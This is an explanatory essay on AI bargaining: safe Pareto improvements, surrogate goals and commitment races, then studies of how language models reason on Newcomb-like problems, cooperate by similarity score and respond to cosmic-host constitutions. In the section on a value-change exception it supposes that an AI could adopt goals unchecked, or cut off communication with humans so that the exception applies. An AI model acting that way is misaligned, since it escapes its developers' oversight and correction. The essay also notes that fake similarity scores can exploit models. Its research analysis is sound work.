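The renegotiation programs that fall back on 40 units each show how serious this could be. Without renegotiation, each side demanded 60 one time in three and got 46.7 on average. With renegotiation, if B demands, A gets 40 whether it demands or yields. If B yields, A gets 60 by demanding and 50 by yielding. Demanding is never worse and sometimes better, so both sides have a reason to write default programs that always demand. Each would then get 40 every time, less than the 46.7 it averaged without renegotiation.

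A party can respond by agreeing to an SPI only with counterparts that haven't raised their demands because of the SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two versions of this requirement. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI, which others could verify by reading the agent's default program. "Foreknowledge independence" also requires that the agent's demands not depend on whether it expected the other side to take part.

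Foreknowledge independence is much harder to verify. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who expects an AI with surrogate goals to manage their resources in 20 years. They might train more aggressive AIs in the meantime because they expect failed threats to be harmless. An inspector would need to know why they trained each AI the way they did. Rival companies might keep good enough records, but a civilisation could hardly check the motives behind millions of years of another's design choices. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether this stricter requirement is necessary.

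### Why compare an SPI with the default?

Oesterheld has identified another gap in the case for SPIs. A plan can be better than what an agent would have done by default without being the agent's best option. With a surrogate goal, B loses 10.5 on average instead of 22.5. But if B always refused, and A predicted this and made no threat, B would lose nothing. It isn't obvious why B should compare the surrogate goal only with its habit of giving in 70% of the time.

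He suggests that B could make the two decisions separately, first adopting the surrogate goal and only then deciding how to respond to threats. If B decides to refuse them all, and A threatens the sphere anyway, B loses the sphere instead of the habitat. On this view, the surrogate goal is compatible with refusing threats and reduces the damage when refusal fails to deter them.

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap differently, by looking for changes that improve on every program an agent might have used, so they don't have to single out a default. They still have to show that each agent would want to make the change before knowing what the others will do, which requires assumptions about the agents' beliefs.

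Oesterheld's solution is simpler, but it works only if the AI adopts the surrogate goal before committing itself to a bargaining policy.

### How early choices could rule out SPIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, since everyone stands to gain. But it thinks this is uncertain enough to need attention, because AIs or the people overseeing them could mistakenly rule out SPIs before understanding them.

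Settling demands too early can undermine a surrogate goal, and this is a particular danger in a commitment race. An AI that already has a surrogate goal when it sets its demands cares about the threats it will face, so it has a reason to keep those demands moderate. If its makers set its demands first and plan to add the surrogate goal later, they can be greedy, because they will lose nothing when threats fail. A counterpart that suspects this may refuse to target the surrogate goal instead of the original one. Waiting can also be risky, because it may be harder to give both sides a reason to use an SPI once one of them has moved.

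A ban on changing values without human approval could also stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal, for example after a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception that would let an AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't consult humans. It thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

That may be too optimistic. Developers want such a ban because an AI that can change its own values might end up with goals they never intended and might not be able to correct. Under the exception, the AI itself would decide what counts as a surrogate goal, at a time when nobody could check its judgement. A mistake could lead it to use resources to protect a worthless object, much as some models in the language-model experiment behaved differently when money was about to burn for other reasons. A badly designed AI might even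 cut off communication to make the exception apply.

An AI at an interstellar frontier could rarely consult its distant makers before making a decision, so the exception, which sounds narrow, could apply throughout its dealings with another civilisation.

Developers could avoid much of this risk by approving a surrogate goal in advance. They could specify its object, the kinds of threat it covers and how the AI should behave when there is no threat. The AI may not need new values. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI only needs a policy of giving in to surrogate threats as often as it would to the original ones. The three-step procedure for language models works this way, and renegotiation programs don't require a change of values either. A ban on value changes could therefore stay in place as long as it clearly permits such policies.

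Advance approval can't cover every threat an AI might face after its makers are gone or out of reach. In those cases, the ban on an AI changing its own values could make a war more destructive than necessary. But developers can't yet reliably check what goals an AI has given itself, so approving a few policies in advance seems safer than giving the AI general permission to change its values.

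## What today's models show about bargaining and decision theory

Researchers can already test how AI systems bargain and how they reason about being predicted. Language models are the closest existing systems to the early AIs discussed so far, and AI companies use them to help build newer models.

But an answer to a puzzle is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real dispute. The model loses nothing whichever answer it gives, and it may have learned its answer from people who discussed the same puzzle online.

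A good result in a realistic negotiation can also mislead. Jiang and Wang (2026) point out in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* that a negotiation assistant can reach a good deal without accurately predicting how the other person will respond. They examined 113 works and found only nine evaluations that measured a real person's response to an action chosen by the system or the experimenter. Only two of these also compared the response with an explicit forecast. In a separate check of 25 works on language models, they found no experiment that met their conditions for testing such forecasts. Their audit concerns human counterparts, but acausal trade and deterring threats also depend on prediction, so a test that records only the size of the deal would miss an important ability.

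A system may also predict its counterpart correctly and then fail to use the prediction. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from simple two-player games. Jev, the system under test, chose the right action in 32% of the cases where it had separately predicted the other player's action correctly, and in 35% of the cases where it had predicted wrongly. When the description of the game included the other player's action, Jev chose correctly 98% of the time. So Jev could often predict the other player's action and could respond well when told it, but usually failed when it had to predict and respond in one step. A model that defects against its own twin might be reasoning like a CDT agent, or it might just be failing to use a correct prediction.

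### Skill and attitude on Newcomb-like questions

Perez and colleagues wrote questions about Newcomb's problem for language models in 2022, but these soon became too easy for newer models. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset that measures models' skill in decision theory separately from their attitudes. The skill questions have correct answers, such as the option evidential decision theory recommends in a given case, while the attitude questions ask what the model itself would do.

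The researchers found that more skilled models tended to favour EDT over CDT. One possible explanation is that all models lean towards EDT, and skilled models are just better at working out what it recommends. To check this, they compared models' answers to skill and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's overall skill still helped to predict its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario.

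DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also separates skill from attitude. According to Epoch AI, which publishes DTBench results, it has 407 skill questions and 130 attitude questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which also found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

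The reason for this trend is much less clear. On DTBench, the correlation between skill and rejecting CDT's answers is about 0.8 across all models, where 1 would be a perfect match. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's, so skill alone probably doesn't explain the trend. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date correlates with rejecting CDT's answers about as strongly as skill does, so the cause could be anything that changed steadily from one model to the next, including the training data.

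We can also learn little from these tests about which alternative to CDT a model prefers. Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Seventeen remained after excluding those with a design problem. EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of these, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the disagreement. For the same reason, agreement with EDT on similar questions wouldn't show whether a model would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the two theories differ.

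Another 16 questions may measure something other than the model's own attitude. In an example from the comments on *opus 4 7 part 1 the model card*, an assistant notices that a program will train an AI to behave more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent, and the question is whether it must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model could favour EDT and still answer that the assistant has no duty to warn anyone. Such questions probably make Opus 4.7 seem less favourable to EDT than it is.

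Models may also know the popular answer to a famous puzzle without applying the reasoning behind it to other problems. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports an informal poll in which all the major models took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. One possible explanation it gives is that people who write about decision theory online often favour such answers. Yet Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking in an unfamiliar question with the same structure as the smoking problem. In that version, EDT and FDT both recommend smoking, because an agent that has already noticed its urge to smoke learns nothing more about whether it has the lesion by smoking.

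The wording of the prompt can also change a model's answer. In another informal test, Anthropic's Claude Fable took both boxes by default, but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. If one sentence can reverse a model's answer, that answer is weak evidence of how the model would treat a counterpart that had predicted its choice.

### Cooperation between similar models

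Kundu and colleagues tested how models act in games as well as their opinions about puzzles. They had nine models play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten responses at each similarity score.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, their behaviour varied widely.

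| Model | Response as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from defection to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Moves to full cooperation more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also moves from defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then returns to defection |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
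| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score, with slightly more cooperation at high scores |

The six models in the first three rows began to cooperate fully somewhere between 60% and 80%. Each score comes from only ten responses, so the exact rates are uncertain. A model that cooperates 20% of the time would defect in all ten responses about one time in nine.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Another model checked each response for 17 possible justifications. Maximising their own payoff was an important justification for every model, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments like Hofstadter's, that similar reasoners will make the same choice, became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of responses. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect, as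 a CDT agent would, and defected even when the score was 100%.

How similar a counterpart must be for an agent to cooperate depends on what the agent expects it to do when it doesn't match the agent's choice. The earlier threshold of two thirds for an EDT agent applies if a counterpart that doesn't match does the opposite. If the agent instead expects it to defect regardless, then with the same payoffs cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 1, where *q* is the chance of a match, so the agent should cooperate whenever *q* is above one third. Most of the models that did this calculation assumed that a counterpart that doesn't match would defect regardless, though a few assumed it would do the opposite.

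Kundu and colleagues build a general theory from this. Two agents have similarity *b* if each, when considering a new strategy, expects the other to switch to it too with probability *b* and otherwise to keep its current strategy. A strategy is an equilibrium if, given that expectation, neither agent expects to do better by switching. If *b* is 0, this is the ordinary equilibrium of game theory. If *b* is 1, the agents behave like exact copies and choose the best strategy they could share. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that the models played, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when *b* is above one half.

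Larger groups are harder. Kundu and colleagues prove that in any such equilibrium among *n* equally similar players, each gets within

(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) × (its best possible payoff − its worst)

of what it would get from the best shared strategy. If *b* is 95%, the most that each of two players can lose is 5% of the range between its best and worst payoffs. With 11 players, the limit rises to 40%. The models also found cooperation much harder in a game with more than two players. This is discouraging for ECL, though ECL needs only enough of the other agents to help.

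In Chicken, the score affected the models mainly when it was low. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma than about disputes in which each side wants the other to yield.

### False signs of similarity

An agent should cooperate because of a similarity score only if the score is evidence about how its counterpart will choose. Most of the models Kundu and colleagues tested ignored this condition. The researchers told five of them where the score supposedly came from, with sources including moral dilemmas, personality tests, Newcomb-like problems, coin tosses and die rolls. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified scores from coins and dice as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when such a score reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in an earlier test when the prompt said only that a similarity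 score existed but was unavailable.

A counterpart could exploit such a model by faking a high score and then defecting. PrudentBot and FairBot avoid this because they look for proof of what the other program will do. Nobody can yet prove what a language model will do, but one model can read another's answers and its explanations of them. Kundu and colleagues had models read these to rate their own similarity to others, then gave them the ratings before they played. They compared these ratings with scores from a formula that usually just measured how often two models gave the same answer.

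The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the five models achieved on average. Always defecting would score 0%, and always cooperating 100%.

| Test used to measure similarity | Score from the formula | Score from the model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality | 71% | 63% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
| Expert-level exam questions | 2% | 62% |

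The models often gave different answers to the exam questions, so the formula gave them low similarity scores and they nearly always defected. But when they read each other's answers and reasoning on the same exam, they judged each other quite similar and often cooperated. These ratings depended more on the rater than on the model it rated. A superintelligence that made the same mistake could judge a rival to be similar to itself just because the rival explained itself in familiar terms.

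According to Kundu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln suggests that expected agreement is a better basis for cooperation. When models learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, their cooperation depended on this and not on whether the other player was the same model. To cooperate on this basis, superintelligences of different origins would need to recognise shared reasoning in a very different design.

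Similarity scores also compare fairly well with other ways of getting models to cooperate. In an earlier set of experiments, binding contracts worked best, followed by a mediator, information about reputation, and repeated play. The moral and personality scores in the table would come second, just ahead of the mediator. The models' own ratings ranged from about as effective as contracts to between reputation and repeated play, depending on how the models rated themselves. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used somewhat different models, but it fits the argument that verifiable commitments help with the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also suggests that today's models don't cooperate reliably just because they will meet again.

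### Constitutions that refer to a cosmic host

Bostrom would like designers to make an AI willing to respect the norms of a cosmic host. The LessWrong post *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* tests whether written principles can make current models willing to do this. It uses 30 scenarios, written by language models and inspired by science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, a model chooses between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. The post compares each model's choices with and without a "constitution", a document of principles placed in the prompt.

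The constitutions began as a list of 37 clauses modelled on Anthropic's early published principles. Six AI delegates, each with a different ethical outlook, proposed changes to every clause, and a further step combined their proposals. One version expresses 10% confidence that a cosmic host exists, and another 90%. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's web page, instead describes the percentage as the voting weight of the delegate that represented the host, so it isn't entirely clear what the researcher varied.

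Another constitution leaves out aliens, simulations and human welfare. Under it, the model should choose policies that it would want similar agents everywhere to follow, much as a UDT or FDT agent would. The table shows how many percentage points each constitution added to the share of answers that followed cosmic norms.

| Model | 90% constitution | Constitution about policies only |
|---|---|---|
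| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro followed cosmic norms in 18% of its answers. The 10% constitution reduced this by 15 points.

Claude models moved less, and not always in the intended direction. Under the 90% constitution, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of answers favouring cosmic norms rose by 10 points. Claude Opus 4.5's share favouring human welfare fell by 18 points, but reducing suffering gained 15 points and cosmic norms only 4 (figures are rounded). Claude Opus 4.6 moved by just 3 points. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 resisted the constitution and GPT-5.1 moved slightly away from cosmic norms, and both strongly favoured reducing suffering.

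These figures come from few answers. Most tests used three runs, and a 3-point change is equivalent to changing the answer in one of the 30 scenarios. Even Gemini 3 Pro's 17 points equal about five.

The author suggests that Gemini responds to the structure of the reasoning, since its answers moved more under the constitution about policies, which doesn't mention aliens. But that constitution also lacks a rule, included in the 90% version, that gives absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. In one scenario, trillions of simulated beings suffer in a system that serves cosmic coordination. Several models that had favoured keeping the system running changed their answer under the 90% constitution and cited this rule. Gemini may therefore have given more cosmic answers under the constitution about policies partly because it lacked the rule.

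As another check, the models also answered the 2024 questions on Newcomb-like problems. The 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro towards EDT by 29 points, Gemini 3 Flash by 20, Opus 4.5 by 12 and GPT-5.1 by 6. This supports the idea that Gemini was following the argument. OLMo Instruct moved towards CDT, which makes its cosmic answers look more like a reaction to the wording. Opus 4.5 reasoned more like an EDT agent but still gave few cosmic answers, so a model's decision theory doesn't determine whose values it will help.

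The author proposes a stronger test, which is to give a model a constitution of similar length and structure but without a coherent argument about decisions. If Gemini's answers shifted just as much, the argument would not have caused the original shift.

Longer conversations gave further reasons for caution. In a debate between two instances of Claude Opus 4.1, the one asked to be more sympathetic to the cosmic host gave up that position by about the 24th turn. In two discussions among three models, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the 10% constitution expressed 90% confidence, even though the other models quoted the text to it. Later attempts to reproduce the error failed, but a model that misreads its own principles would be a dangerous negotiator even if those principles were good.

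### Planned tests of reasoning about SPIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk says that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), but it acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal. It plans to test models more systematically for two kinds of failure. A model might endorse an action that unwisely rules out SPIs, such as an unconditional ban on changing an AI's values. It might also fail to consider SPIs when they are relevant, or reason about them confusedly.

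The organisation is looking for clear mistakes instead of judging how models bargain in general, because it worries that training against broad habits could have harmful side effects, such as making AIs delay commitments that an SPI needs. If it finds clear mistakes, it may share examples with safety teams at AI companies and help them design remedies.

According to the paper, such mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unclear how well the results will apply to future AIs. Rare mistakes could still matter, because an AI that rules out SPIs in 1% of important negotiations has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 of them, if the mistakes are independent. With a 1% failure rate, ten trials of the kind Kundu and colleagues ran would show no failures about 90% of the time.

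### Whether training can set these dispositions

Training can instil some narrow bargaining habits. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned a model to adopt a surrogate goal, though this had some side effects.

Broader attitudes seem to change whether or not developers intend it. More capable models tend to favour EDT, though it is unlikely that every company set out to make them do so. Even without a constitution, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 chose human welfare about 20 points less often than Opus 4.5 in the cosmic scenarios, a slightly larger change than the 90% constitution produced in Opus 4.5's answers. A new version can also weaken one disposition while leaving a related one intact. The 90% constitution had less effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro than on Gemini 3 Pro, but the effect of the constitution about policies did not shrink.

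In the constitution experiments, the principles appeared only in the prompt, so the results don't show what training a model on them would do. Training might overcome the resistance of Claude and GPT models, or it might teach them to repeat the principles without acting on them.

In a more direct experiment, researchers would train two copies of one model to bargain differently. One could follow Yudkowsky's graded rule, for instance, while the other gives in to threats. Researchers could then give both copies the same further training in unrelated skills and test them in unfamiliar disputes. They could also let each copy help train a successor. If the difference in bargaining disappeared after one or two generations, designers would have little reason to expect such training to affect an encounter in the distant future. If it persisted, the case for choosing these habits carefully now would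 be much stronger.
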